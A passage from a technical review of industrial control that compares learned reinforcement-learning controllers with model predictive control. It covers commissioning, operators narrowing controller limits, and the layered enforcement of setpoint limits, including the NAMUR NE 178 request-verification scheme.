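| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation below the supply target (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Average running time of heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

In simulation, the policy was cheaper than the rules and kept the water closer to its target temperature. On the real network, it cost slightly more than the rules and let the supply temperature fall much further below target. Three days is a small sample, and the two real runs started from different conditions, but the increase from 1.1 to 3.5 °C is large. The policy had trained with the same preset choices and minimum running time, so the simulator is a more likely cause than these limits. When the researchers calibrated the simulator against plant data,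 several parameters ended up at the edges of their allowed ranges, which suggests that the model or the measurements contained errors.

The simulated running time of 4.4 hours is not far above the three-hour minimum, so the limit may often have kept a unit on when the policy would have switched it off. On the real network the average was 10.8 hours, so the limit probably mattered less. An engineer who used the simulation to estimate how often the limit would override the policy could therefore have been badly wrong.

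The policy also behaved oddly within its limits. It left the second heat-and-power unit off the whole time and kept switching the storage between charging and discharging. The minimum running time applied only to the heat-and-power units, so it did not prevent the switching. The switching helped keep the network stable but did not take advantage of changes in the electricity price, one of the main reasons for having storage.

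The published results do not include how often the rule-based controller had to step in. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides results from the real experiments, which may allow others to work out the number. Similar releases from more plants would be useful. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployed cooling controllers has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

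## How engineers stage variables and limits during commissioning

Published trials of learned controllers give little detail on how engineers widened the limits as they came to trust the controllers. For MPC, textbooks and suppliers' manuals mostly give the same order of work: engineers test the plant, fit the model, run the controller with its outputs disconnected, and then connect them. They are much less specific about how many variables to switch on first and how wide to set their ranges.

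### Testing the plant

Engineers must choose limits before the controller exists, when they decide how far to move each MV in the tests that produce the model. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* estimates the largest safe step by dividing the permitted change in the CV by a rough gain for that MV and CV, obtained from a short pretest. If the reactor's purity may change by 0.4 points and rises by 0.5 points per degree, the temperature setpoint can move by 0.8 °C. The estimate covers only the purity's final value, so the purity may stray further before it settles.

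The chapter also quotes a rule from some MPC vendors that the full test should last six times the longest settling time for each MV and each measured disturbance. A unit with six MVs, three measured disturbances and a longest settling time of four hours would need 216 hours, or nine days around the clock.

Some engineers run a controller during the step test. *Automated closed loop step testing of process units* (Harmse, 2004), a patent assigned to Aspen Technology, describes a controller with slow tuning and deliberately over-cautious values for the controlled variables. The controller steps one manipulated variable at a time while all the controlled variables are within safe limits.

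### Running with the outputs disconnected

The finished controller first runs in prediction mode. It reads the plant's measurements and calculates predictions and moves, but the existing controls keep running the plant. Engineers compare the predictions with how the plant actually behaves. Once the predictions look right, they check whether the calculated moves are reasonable.

Siemens' *Configuration of the MPC10x10 for Tennessee Eastman Benchmark Process* (2014) describes how to check the predictions of a controller with six manipulated variables (MVs) and five controlled variables (CVs) on a simulated chemical plant. The operator's screen shows each CV's predicted value at five future points. With the MVs held constant, the predictions should start at the present measurement and level off where the CV later settles.

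A model whose predictions match the measurements can still be dangerous to use. In *Engineering Technique For Successful Advanced Control Of Plants Using Multi-Variable Controller*, Watanabe compares two models of the same distillation process that fit the measurements about equally well. In one model, the strongest combination of moves has 165.3 times the effect of the weakest; in the other, the ratio is only 4.5. Watanabe treats a ratio above 100 as ill-conditioned. The first model came from a test in which reflux and steam changed almost simultaneously, which made it impossible to separate their effects. A controller using this model would make extremely large moves to cancel a small disturbance. Engineers could find the problem before the controller acts by inspecting its calculated moves or computing the ratio.

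Many RL policies make no predictions, so engineers can inspect only the moves the policies request. These requests can mislead while the outputs are disconnected from the plant. If a policy adds its corrections to a running total, the total winds up because no correction reaches the plant. Engineers can avoid this by resetting the total to the applied output at each interval, but then they see only single moves and never a sequence in which each move responds to the effect of the last.

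### The first moves

Siemens recommends a handover in two steps. First, the engineer switches the MPC to automatic while the basic loops still use their own setpoints, and the MPC's outputs copy those setpoints. The engineer then switches the loops to take their setpoints from the MPC, which starts to control from the values already in use, so the plant should show no bump. The engineer waits for a steady state before testing target changes.

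As an option for a very cautious start, Siemens suggests temporarily limiting each MV to a narrow band around its present value before the first switch to automatic. The manual gives no width for the band.

The controller takes move limits in units per second, and the screen shows two decimal places by default. The reactor's limit of 0.2 °C per minute is 0.0033 °C per second, which would appear as 0.00, and an engineer who tightened it tenfold would see no change in the displayed value.

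Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, say commissioning usually takes two to three weeks. They estimate that 50–70% of the effort goes into the models, because engineers often replace some of them or change their gains to get acceptable control. According to the textbook chapter, commissioning can take as long as the plant tests or longer.

Two to three weeks leave time for only a few tests on a slow process. In Siemens' simulations, each test covered 72 hours of plant time, so the five target changes alone covered 15 days. One of them, a change in the product mix, drove two of the six MVs to their limits. Some combinations of limits also occur only in certain seasons, as Darby and colleagues point out, so commissioning in spring may never test the limits that matter in summer.

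### Acceptance criteria

Watanabe gives one of the few numerical benchmarks, which is that an MPC should generally halve the standard deviation of the controlled variables compared with the basic controls. If it does not, engineers should suspect a considerable mismatch between the model and the plant. He also wants the controller to run in control mode for an unbroken period at least once a week.

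Watanabe's test is unreliable while the limits are narrow. Suppose feed changes push the reactor's purity up and down by 1 point. Cancelling these swings would take temperature changes of 2 °C in either direction, but the temporary band allows only 0.5 °C. Even with a perfect model, the controller could then remove only a quarter of the variation. An engineer who applied the test at this stage might repeat the plant tests unnecessarily, when the narrow band had caused the poor result.

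Engineers rely on custom for much of the remaining judgement. Gous reports that they often judge a controller with remarks such as "That manipulated variable is moving too fast", without a shared measure of what is too fast.

### Adding variables and opening ranges

MPC software makes staging easy. APMonitor's *Dynamic Control Tuning* lists an on/off switch, a maximum move per cycle, and lower and upper bounds for each MV, and engineers can change tuning values while the controller runs. In MathWorks' *Vary Input and Output Bounds at Run Time*, a simulated controller receives new bounds at every interval and keeps its MV within them. The optimiser uses the current bounds in each calculation, so engineers can keep the same model as they widen the bounds from the first narrow band to the full range.

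The procedures do not specify how many MVs to start with, how long each stage should last or how much to widen a range, so engineers rely on site judgement. The closest published advice concerns groups of equipment. Darby and colleagues suggest that a plant with few control engineers start with several small controllers and merge them once it has gained experience and confidence. This also limits the effect of a failure, since operators can switch off one small controller and keep the others running.

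### When an MV is out of service

At every stage except the last, some MVs remain outside the controller. The Wood–Berry model, a standard distillation example that the textbook chapter uses, shows what MPC does about this. Its MVs are the reflux and the steam to the reboiler, in pounds per minute, and its CVs are the compositions of the top and bottom products, in percent by weight. At steady state:

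change at the top = 12.8·(reflux) − 18.9·(steam) + 3.8·(feed)

change at the bottom = 6.6·(reflux) − 19.4·(steam) + 4.9·(feed)

Suppose the feed rises by 0.1 lb/min, about 4%. The table shows the steady-state results of different responses, without move suppression. A weight of 10 means the controller counts that product's squared error ten times as heavily as the other product's.

| Response | Reflux | Steam | Error at the top | Error at the bottom |
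|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +0.38 | +0.49 |
| MPC with both MVs | +0.015 | +0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| MPC with reflux only, equal weights | −0.039 | 0 | −0.12 | +0.23 |
| MPC with reflux only, bottom weighted 10 | −0.062 | 0 | −0.41 | +0.08 |
| MPC with reflux only, top weighted 10 | −0.031 | 0 | −0.01 | +0.29 |

The controller can bring both products back to target with two MVs, but with only one, the weights determine which product stays closer to target. A controller that ranks its CVs strictly and puts the bottom first would lower the reflux by 0.074, which removes the bottom error and leaves the top 0.57 below target. The same trade-off appeared in the textbook chapter's simulations, where both flows were limited to 0.15 lb/min either side of normal. Weighting the bottom product ten times as heavily as the top gave total absolute errors of 34.1 at the bottom and 23.8 at the top. The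 reverse weighting gave 50.5 at the bottom and 10.8 at the top.

The controller still includes the lost MV, here the steam, in its predictions as a measured disturbance, as Qin and Badgwell describe. If an operator raises the steam by 0.02 lb/min by hand, the model predicts that both compositions will eventually fall by almost 0.4 points. The steam takes three minutes to affect either product, but the controller can start correcting with the reflux at the next interval.

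When a larger controller loses an important MV, it may have to rely on weaker ones. The remaining gains may be ill-conditioned, and Darby and colleagues warn that the resulting moves can be large enough to cause cycling or instability. Engineers can examine the possible subsets of variables in advance, or let the software ignore very weak combinations of moves. Darby and colleagues find neither approach fully satisfactory, because the first takes a long time and the second can have unexpected effects.

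### A learned policy with fixed outputs

The best response to the extra feed is to raise the reflux when both MVs are available, but to lower it when the steam is out of service. A policy network that learned the two-MV response and has no input indicating that the steam is frozen will still raise the reflux by 0.015. This increases the top error from 0.38 to 0.58 and the bottom error from 0.49 to 0.59, a worse result than if the policy had done nothing.

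Feedback may not correct the mistake. Suppose the policy waits for the column to settle and then computes its next correction from the two errors. Because a change in steam alone would remove errors of 0.58 and 0.59, the policy leaves the reflux unchanged and requests another 0.030 of steam at this and every later interval. Both products stay off target. If the policy usually removed such errors quickly in training, it now operates for hours in a condition that was rare in training. A trained network would not follow this arithmetic exactly, but it comes closer the better it has learned to coordinate the two MVs.

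An MPC would make much the same mistake if it did not receive the steam loop's status. With that status, it avoids the mistake by recalculating all the other moves.

Widening a range can also rescale a policy's moves, a problem MPC does not have. Some policies output a number between 0 and 1, which software then scales to the permitted range. With a range of 178 to 182 °C, an output of 0.75 means 181 °C. Rescaling to 176–184 °C makes the same output mean 182 °C and doubles every move away from 180 °C. To avoid this, the engineer should keep the original scaling and change the clamp separately, though the policy will then need retraining before it can use the extra range.

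### Remedies for frozen outputs

The simplest remedy is to give the policy a status flag for each MV and the value at which the MV is held. The policy needs both because the held value shows how much steam the column is getting, while the flag shows whether a request for more will have any effect. As with the applied output, the network can learn to use these inputs only if they vary during training.

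Developers therefore have to freeze outputs at random during training. This can make normal operation worse if the policy has no flags. Suppose the policy must choose one response to the extra feed, and the steam is frozen in half of the training runs. The response with the lowest average squared error lowers the reflux by 0.034 and raises the steam by 0.006. When both MVs work, this leaves each product about 0.16 points off target, whereas a policy with flags could reduce the error to zero. If the steam is frozen in only a tenth of the runs, the errors in normal operation are still about 0.09 points. A policy with memory could infer from the column's response that the steam is frozen, but only after the errors have appeared.

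Masking blocks the outputs that are out of service. When a network computes all its outputs at once, masking some of them doesn't change the others, so the reflux still rises by 0.015. Masking works better when the controller scores complete candidate actions, as in the chiller trials, because the controller can hold the steam at its actual value in every candidate and choose the best reflux for that value.

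A separate policy for each subset of MVs avoids the compromise, but the number of non-empty subsets grows from 63 with six MVs to 4,095 with twelve. An engineer could prepare policies only for the planned stages and for the loss of any single MV from the full set, which takes 11 policies for six MVs. Each policy would need its own tests and would have to start from the last applied outputs to avoid a bump at the changeover.

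Tests on real equipment give only indirect evidence about flags and random freezing. NASA's F-15 network received no signal that a tail surface was frozen, but it could adapt because it kept learning in flight, which a policy whose training has ended cannot do. The chiller trials did not isolate the effect of ignoring settings that did not apply to the current cooling mode. The case for using flags and random freezing in a process plant therefore rests mainly on reasoning like the column example.

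### From a subset to the full set

Limits that are safe for each MV alone can be unsafe together. Suppose neither product of the Wood–Berry column may change by more than 0.2 points. By the textbook's estimate, the reflux may then move by 0.0156 lb/min and the steam by 0.0103 lb/min. If the reflux rises and the steam falls by these amounts, the top composition rises by almost 0.4 points, nearly twice the limit. Halving both steps keeps both products within the limit, but each additional MV that affects the same product can add to the change.

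Errors in the model can also stay hidden until two MVs move together. The high-purity column from the discussion of lost direction has a gain of 0.878 from reflux to the top product. Suppose the controller's model uses 0.85, an error of 3%, and its other gains are right. If only the reflux is on and the engineer asks for the top composition to rise by 0.01 units, it rises by 0.0103, which any commissioning engineer would accept. The table shows the result when both MVs are on and the engineer asks for both products to become purer by 0.01.

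| | Correct model | Model with the 3% error |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reflux | +0.71 | −6.03 |
| Change in boilup | +0.71 | −5.95 |
| Actual change at the top (target +0.01) | +0.01 | −0.16 |
| Actual change at the bottom (target −0.01) | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The small error reverses both moves and makes them more than eight times as large. Narrow limits hide most of the damage. If each flow may move by only 0.5 units, the faulty model's best plan lowers the reflux by 0.5 and the boilup by 0.49. The top composition then falls by 0.014, which an engineer could mistake for an ordinary disturbance. The fall of 0.16 appears only after the engineer widens the limits.

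A learned policy can have the same kind of hidden error. While the policy controls three of eight setpoints, operators or the old controller adjust the other five and may correct its mistakes without anyone noticing. Those corrections stop when the policy takes over all eight.

Moving one MV at a time is a poor way to find such errors, though Watanabe recommends it because engineers cannot separate the effects of MVs that always change together. Darby and colleagues argue that for ill-conditioned processes engineers also need coordinated moves, such as large changes in reflux and boilup together, because independent moves reveal the weak combination poorly. Tests can include both kinds of move. In the magazine series *Model Predictive Control*, Darby adds that engineers should test near the expected limits as well as at the normal operating point.

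The same applies each time an engineer switches on another MV. A target change that the new MV can handle alone tests little. In the high-purity column, a useful test would be to raise both purity targets slightly, because only a coordinated change in reflux and boilup can make both products purer. Six MVs form 15 pairs, and testing each pair for 72 hours would take 45 days, two to three times the usual length of commissioning.

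## How operators narrow the limits of controllers in service

Engineers may spend weeks widening a controller's limits during commissioning, but on most sites operators can narrow them again from the control room. In *Switching off*, Boder, a control consultant, describes investigating an optimiser that operators had switched off and left off. It coordinated several model predictive controllers on a fluid catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. Boder found that over time the operators had clamped most of the upper and lower limits on the flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on the controlled variables. Nearly all the controllers were up against their limits, so the optimiser had nothing left to adjust.

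Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers in refineries and petrochemical plants, though he gives no count. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) also describes limits "pinched in by operators" as common.

### From optimiser to setpoint holder

Boder illustrates the effect with a distillation column that has two manipulated variables (MVs), the temperature at the top and the flow to the reboiler, which heats the bottom. The MV limits form a rectangle when one variable is plotted against the other, and the optimiser can only choose points inside it. As operators tighten the limits, the rectangle shrinks around the current operating point.

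Some invented numbers show what this costs. Suppose the top product contains 1.0% impurity and may contain 1.4%. Each extra degree at the top yields more product, worth €100 an hour, but adds 0.2 points of impurity. Each extra tonne per hour (t/h) through the reboiler costs €20 an hour in heat and removes 0.1 points. The pressure drop across the column, a warning of flooding, reaches its limit when the flow has risen by 4 t/h. If ΔT and ΔF are the changes in temperature and flow, the optimiser maximises

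gain = 100·ΔT − 20·ΔF

subject to 0.2·ΔT − 0.1·ΔF ≤ 0.4 and ΔF ≤ 4.

| Permitted ΔT (°C) | Permitted ΔF (t/h) | Chosen ΔT | Chosen ΔF | Gain (€ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±6 | ±6 | +4 | +4 | 320 |
| ±6 | ±1 | +2.5 | +1 | 230 |
| ±0.5 | ±1 | +0.5 | −1 | 70 |
| ±0.1 | ±0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 12 |

With the full ranges, each additional t/h of flow costs €20 in heat and lets the temperature rise by another 0.5 °C, which earns €50. Once the temperature can rise by only 0.5 °C, impurity is no longer a concern and extra heat earns nothing, so the optimiser lowers the flow instead of raising it.

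*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues) warns that a clamp in one place can make the optimiser cut the feed or use more steam somewhere else, and that it is hard to trace the move back to the clamp. An operator who clamped a temperature last week could easily mistake the falling feed flow for a fault and clamp that too.

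Elnawawi and colleagues also cite a rule that when a linear optimiser has found its best point, the number of MVs between their limits equals the number of CVs at theirs. In the first row of the table, both MVs are free and the optimiser holds both impurity and pressure drop at their limits. In the second row, one MV is free and only impurity is at its limit. In the last two rows, neither MV is free, and the controller just sends the same two setpoints at every interval. Boder says plants in this state have gone back to a kind of "setpoint control".

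### A controller that still counts as on

The usual measure of a controller's health is its service factor, the percentage of time it is switched on. Every row of the table could therefore have a service factor of 100%. Suppose one column's controller runs with its full ranges for 80% of the time, and an identical column's controller runs all the time with the ranges in the third row. The second has the higher service factor, but it averages €70 an hour, compared with €256 for the first, assuming a controller earns nothing while it is off.

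*Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*, an article by the consultant Allan Kern in Control Engineering, reports that controllers commonly stay on while their performance degrades badly. Kern suggests also recording how much the controller moves its MVs and how often operators change a setpoint, an output or a mode. He invented a "model-less" alternative to MPC, so he has an interest in showing that conventional controllers do worse than their records suggest, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on his claims.

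Published uptime figures don't show how much room controllers had to move while they were on. A 2006 article in Oil & Gas Journal cites an average uptime of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008) proposes replacing uptime with "effective utilization", which counts the manipulated variables a controller can actually move.

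### Why operators tighten the limits

Stephanie Guerlain, Greg Jamieson and two colleagues studied MPC from the operators' side in *The MPC Elucidator* (2002), which Johnsen (2011) reprints in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*. They used cognitive task analysis, a method for working out what a job requires people to notice, remember and decide. They concluded that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not help operators enough to monitor the controller, diagnose its problems or adjust it. Three of the four worked for Honeywell, which sells MPC, and patents on their new displays were pending. That gave them a reason to find fault with the old displays, though Honeywell presumably sold displays of that kind itself.

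MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* reproduce one of the old pages, which lists more than twenty numbers and settings for a single temperature in an FCC, with no graph. According to the slides, a typical controller has 20 to 30 CVs and 6 to 8 MVs, so an operator looking for a forgotten clamp might have to read dozens of such pages. Some controllers are much larger. The one on Burnaby's FCC has over 100 variables, and plotting each one's value, target and two limits takes more than 400 curves.

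Elnawawi and colleagues report that forgotten clamps were among the problems Guerlain and her colleagues found. Operators tighten, or clamp, a limit because an instrument is faulty or conditions in part of the plant are unusual. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal. By then nobody remembers to restore the limit, and on a plant that runs in shifts, the operator who tightened it may well be off duty.

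Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, compared the limits in force on a fluid catalytic cracker's distillation column at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava with those in the controller's technical documentation. Operators there temporarily tighten limits to handle disturbances. In 48 hours of data, they tightened one limit for 12 hours and then restored it. Two others still differed from the documentation, and Vargan and colleagues recommend that the refinery investigate them. Two days of data from one column can't show how often limits stay tightened longer than needed.

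Operators may also narrow the limits because they mistrust the controller. Boder suggests that they may dislike the combination of MVs that a controller moves to relieve a constraint, much as ENEOS's operators in Yokkaichi wanted to stop an RL controller whose valve movements surprised them. The controller's moves may be correct, in which case the operators need an explanation, or the operators may know of a constraint that nobody put into the controller. Boder also describes operators who missed the training because they were on a long break or normally worked outside the control room, and a few who prefer to run the unit themselves. He gives most of these as reasons for switching a controller off, but operators can get much the same result less conspicuously by clamping it.

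The controller may also perform worse than it did at commissioning because heat exchangers foul, feed rates change and models drift. The 2006 article adds a commercial cause. A plant that used to sell everything it could make may now run at lower rates and try to save energy, which puts different MVs at their limits. The controller then works with a combination of free MVs that nobody tested, and it may behave badly even though its settings have not changed.

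### Estimates of the loss

The most quoted figures come from people who sell remedies. According to the 2006 article in Oil & Gas Journal, MPC and optimisation projects commonly deliver only 50% of their original value within three years. The article also divides controllers into four groups:

- 25% fail within months.
- 40% fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring.
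- 25% go on delivering reduced benefits, with good support but no monitoring.
- 10% deliver growing benefits, with adequate support and online monitoring.

It gives no source for this split and introduces a case study of monitoring software. None of the figures separates clamping from failed instruments, drifting models or staff who left.

The 2008 article, by two employees of the monitoring-software company Matrikon, puts the benefit of MPC at about 1.4% of operating costs. If clamping and other causes together halve that benefit, a plant with operating costs of €100 million a year loses about €0.7 million a year. This is at best a rough guide to the size of the problem, because both the 1.4% and the halving are estimates by interested parties.

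Vargan and colleagues come closer to measuring the loss because they calculate it for each limit separately. They solve the controller's steady-state optimisation twice, once with all the limits in force and once with a single limit restored to its documented value, and take the difference in cost. A quicker version uses the Lagrange multiplier, which is the gain per unit from relaxing a limit slightly. In the second row of the table above, the multiplier on the reboiler flow's upper limit is €30 an hour per t/h (€50 of product less €20 of heat), so relaxing that limit by 3 t/h recovers the missing €90 an hour.

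In the hour that Vargan and colleagues examine most closely, operators had tightened three of the limits that were holding the Slovnaft controller back, by 1, 10 and 3.5 units. The multipliers were 9,999, 9,999 and about 93. Vargan and colleagues rank limits by multiplier, so the first two tie, even though the second clamp caused ten times the loss because operators had tightened it ten times as much. The losses are in units of the controller's objective, not money, and the two identical values of 9,999 look more like a manually entered penalty weight than a market price. The method is therefore better at identifying clamps than at estimating their financial cost.

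### When the clamp is right

All these estimates assume that the controller would use the extra range well, which it may not. Suppose fouling in the example column means that extra heat no longer removes any impurity, but the model still predicts a fall of 0.1 points per t/h. With its full ranges, the controller moves towards +4 °C and +4 t/h, where the impurity would be 1.8%. As measurements correct its predictions, it brings the temperature back to +2 °C but leaves the flow at +4 t/h, because the model predicts that any less heat would spoil the product. The gain at these settings is €120 an hour.

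If an operator notices that the heat is wasted and fixes the flow at its old value, the temperature still settles at +2 °C and the gain is €200. The clamp is worth €80 an hour and avoids the off-specification product made before the temperature settles.

Someone reviewing this clamp with the controller's own model would recommend removing it. The model predicts that the extra 4 t/h would allow another 2 °C and add €120 an hour, but in the plant it would lose €80 an hour. Vargan and colleagues' calculation has the same weakness because it uses a copy of the controller's model. The plant's records can't show the effect of the extra flow either while the clamp holds the flow constant, as with the reactor setpoint stuck at 182 °C.

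Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, found a written procedure that tells operators to work around a controller. They visited more than five refineries and spent over a week in formal observation. In one incident they studied, a fluid catalytic cracker had lost half its combustion air because of a faulty blower. The temperature fell, and the basic control loop was designed to respond by adding hot catalyst, which, without enough air, would lower the temperature further. The plant's official procedure was to give the loop an abnormally low temperature setpoint so that it would not add more catalyst. Operators need to be able to make such changes quickly, and an optimiser's estimate of lost profit would not have been relevant.

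Krebsbach and Musliner also point out that an optimiser pushes the plant into the corners of its permitted region. When one of its assumptions fails, the plant has little margin left, and the operators, who usually switch the controller off at that point, have to start their recovery from there. Some of the profit lost to a tight limit is therefore exchanged for room to handle the next upset, a benefit that a steady-state calculation leaves out. Musliner worked for Honeywell, and he and Krebsbach were arguing for a new kind of automation that they had helped develop, so they had reason to stress the failures of existing controllers. Their evidence is anecdotal, so it can show that some workarounds are justified but not what share of clamps these make up.

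### Displays that explain the moves

Guerlain and her colleagues replaced the number tables with small graphical symbols. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides show that each symbol marks the variable's current value, the limits set by operators and the wider limits set by engineers, so an operator can quickly see when a range has been narrowed. The symbols also show whether the optimiser is pushing the variable up or down. The design includes a log and a way to test "what if" changes.

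Twenty years later, Elnawawi and colleagues heard from industry contacts that plants had not adopted the product as widely as expected. Slides from the same project, the University of British Columbia's *L1a Visualization Example*, describe it as the only existing solution the team could find in the literature. The idea is plausible, but the slow uptake means there is little experience to judge it by.

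Elnawawi and colleagues propose their own displays. One shows the model's gains as a coloured map, which is easier to scan than a spreadsheet. Another applies "partial pivoting", which recalculates the gains to account for the current limits. In the example column, the ordinary gains give the effect of temperature and flow on impurity. With impurity at its limit, the pivoted gain is 0.5 °C of temperature for each t/h of flow, which directly shows why the optimiser raises the temperature. They demonstrate the displays on industrial cases, which is a weaker test than counting how many limits operators clamp with and without the displays.

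An explanation of this kind needs a table of gains. Every linear MPC has one, but an RL policy usually doesn't, so its operators would have less information to explain a surprising move and more reason to tighten the clamp.

### Limit reviews, training and locks

Slovnaft uses Vargan and colleagues' calculation to give its engineers a ranked list of limits to restore. On average, about three limits an hour need checking, which is manageable. Restoring them one at a time can mislead engineers. In the third row of the table, opening only the flow's range makes the optimiser lower the flow by 3 t/h instead of 1 t/h. The gain rises from €70 to €110 an hour, but the flow moves further from the 4 t/h increase it would reach with both ranges open. Engineers need to review the limits together and ask the operators why each one is there before removing it.

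McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* describes furnaces whose operators had set overly cautious temperature limits. The company operating the furnaces involved operators and metallurgists in setting the controllers' objectives and gave the plant's leaders a dashboard of controller performance. The case is weak evidence of the dashboard's effect because McKinsey sells this kind of advice and the company made several changes at once.

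Boder recommends training operators at the control panel, shift by shift, backed up by a day in a classroom with a simulator. Such training depends on someone being willing to correct mistakes. Krebsbach and Musliner talked to a trainer who recorded operators' errors but would not mention them to the operators for fear of causing offence.

The strictest remedy is to lock the limits, so that operators can switch the controller on and off but change only the few limits they need to run the plant. Boder reports that few sites do this. The main advantage is that operators can no longer disable a controller unnoticed. If they dislike what it does, they have to switch it off, the service factor falls, and the engineers have to deal with the cause. However, locking the limits also takes a tool away from good operators. In the fouled column, the operator who spotted the wasted heat could not have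 held the flow constant and kept the useful half of the controller running. A compromise would be to let operators tighten any limit for a shift or two, after which it returns to its previous value unless an engineer has agreed to keep the change.

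## Where limits are enforced, and the alarms and trips outside them

The limits that operators tighten from the control room are usually in the supervisory controller. A setpoint from that controller may pass through several other limits before it moves a valve, and each one protects against different faults.

### From the request to the valve

Suppose the learned controller now sets the reactor's steam flow, as a percentage of its maximum, instead of the temperature setpoint. The flow is at 50%, and the controller may set it between 45% and 55% and change it by at most 0.5 percentage points per minute. Then the measurements change, and the policy outputs 58%.

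The software around the policy clips the request to 50.5% and sends it to a supervisory server. The server checks the value against its own limits and passes it to the DCS, where the steam flow loop may have another range clamp and rate limit on its setpoint. The loop then calculates how far the valve should open. At the valve, a positioner compares the stem's actual position with that target and adjusts the air pressure until the two match. The valve can't open past its mechanical stop.

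The table shows a typical arrangement, though plants divide the work differently.

| Place of the limit | Who can usually change it | What it protects against | How the controller learns that the limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller's own software | Its developers | A bad output from the policy | The same program holds both values |
| Supervisory server | Control engineers, often operators too | Also errors in the rest of the learned software | Only if the server returns the applied value |
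| DCS block | Control engineers | Also errors in the server | By reading back the loop's actual setpoint |
| Valve positioner | Instrument technicians | Also a wrong signal from the DCS | By reading the measured valve position |
| Mechanical stop | Maintenance staff, at the valve | Also a faulty positioner | Only from the measured position or flow |

A limit can stop only errors that arise before it in this chain. The mechanical stop therefore covers the most faults, but it is the crudest limit. The DCS can hold the steam flow below 55%, whereas the positioner and the stop limit only the valve's opening, and the flow through a given opening changes with steam pressure.

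Operators can also change the limits on the supervisory server. At the Slovnaft refinery they mostly tighten the documented limits, but Vargan and colleagues mention that they sometimes relax them. A plant that relies on a supervisory limit for protection therefore needs a second limit, lower in the control hierarchy, that operators can't change.

When one setpoint has several limits, they can become inconsistent, so that the controller plans for a wider range than is available. Siemens avoids this by connecting the MPC's limits for manual operation to the setpoint limits of the basic loops. The limits for automatic operation are then equal to the manual limits or narrower. Siemens recommends narrower limits if the process is so nonlinear that control is stable only near the usual operating point.

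Siemens also returns each loop's actual setpoint to the MPC, or the valve's measured position if the MPC moves the valve directly. The MPC copies these values when a loop stops accepting its requests or a CV measurement fails. (A learned controller needs the same values to prevent windup.)

### Faults that disable the limit too

A limit inside the learned controller's software works only as long as that software does. Suppose the program keeps the last applied output in memory, loses it in a restart, and is written to use the policy's first request, 58%, in its place. The move limit then permits anything from 57.5% to 58.5%, the range clamp cuts the result to 55%, and the steam setpoint jumps from 50% to 55% in one interval. A move limit in the DCS, measured from the loop's actual setpoint, would have allowed a rise to only 50.5%.

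Errors can also arise after the clamp. If later code converts percentages to kilograms per hour with the wrong factor, the software sends a wrong setpoint even though the clamp worked. An attacker who controls the software can remove the clamp. NASA enforced the limits on its F-15 network in separate flight computers for similar reasons.

Also enforcing the limit on a second computer doesn't protect against a mistyped number if both computers read it from the same file. If someone types 65% instead of 55% into the learned controller's configuration, and the DCS copies its clamp from there, both limits are wrong. The Siemens arrangement passes the limit in the safer direction, from the basic loops to the controller above them.

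Even separate programs may share hardware. In the Siemens example, the MPC and the basic loops run on the same processor. The loops have higher priority and can interrupt the MPC's calculation, so a slow calculation should not delay them. But if the processor fails, the MPC and the loops' limits both stop.

A clamp also does not protect against frozen software, because the last setpoint remains within its limits. Engineers commonly have the software increase a counter at every interval. If the counter goes unchanged for too long, the DCS stops accepting the software's requests and returns to its ordinary control.

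### Checking requests from outside the control system

Some learned controllers run on company servers or in the cloud, outside the plant's control network. NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation, has published recommendations for connecting such software to existing plants. One, NE 175, gives outside software read-only access to plant data. Another, NE 178 ("verification of request"), adds a way to write to the plant's devices, as Pakala and Diedrich (2025) explain in *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 "Verification of Request" concept*.

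Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, describe a system that puts every request through the six steps of NE 178:

1. Authentication and authorisation establish who sent the request and whether the sender may change that setting.
2. Request verification checks that the request is complete and valid.
3. Mapping translates it into particular settings in the control system. A request for more of one ingredient, for example, may also require more of the others.
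4. Propagation holds the request in a queue, ordered by priority.
5. Acceptance checks whether the plant is ready, for instance by reading its operating mode and any warnings.
6. Mapping verification calculates the final values and compares them with the permitted ranges.

If a request fails at any step, the verification system rejects all of it rather than clipping it. Suppose steam is at 50%, the limit is 55%, and the learned controller requests 58%. A limiter would move the steam towards 55%, but the verification system leaves it at 50%, and would do so even if the request were 55.1%. The learned software therefore still needs to clip its own requests, so that the outer check acts only when that clipping has failed.

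Rejecting the whole request has an advantage over clipping it when several manipulated variables move together. In the high-purity distillation column, clipping the boilup but not the reflux made the bottom product worse. Rejecting both moves would have kept the column at its previous operating point.

A range check doesn't limit how fast a value changes. The system could also enforce a move limit, because it knows the present and final values, but someone would have to write that rule. The queue needs a rule too, because a request can go out of date while it waits. Zhao and colleagues store waiting requests so that they survive a power cut, and a request can specify a relative change, such as 30%. Suppose a request to raise the steam by 4% of its present value is waiting when an operator raises the steam from 50% to 52%. The system then calculates 54.1% instead of the intended 52%, and the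 value passes the range check. An expiry time on each request would prevent most such errors.

Unlike a fixed clamp, the checks can depend on the state of the plant. In *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, Pakala and Diedrich (2024) demonstrate this with a water tank. Outside software can send a request to close the inlet valve, but the system rejects it if the level is below the midpoint between the tank's upper and lower thresholds. If the thresholds are 20% and 80%, for example, it rejects the request when the level is below 50%.

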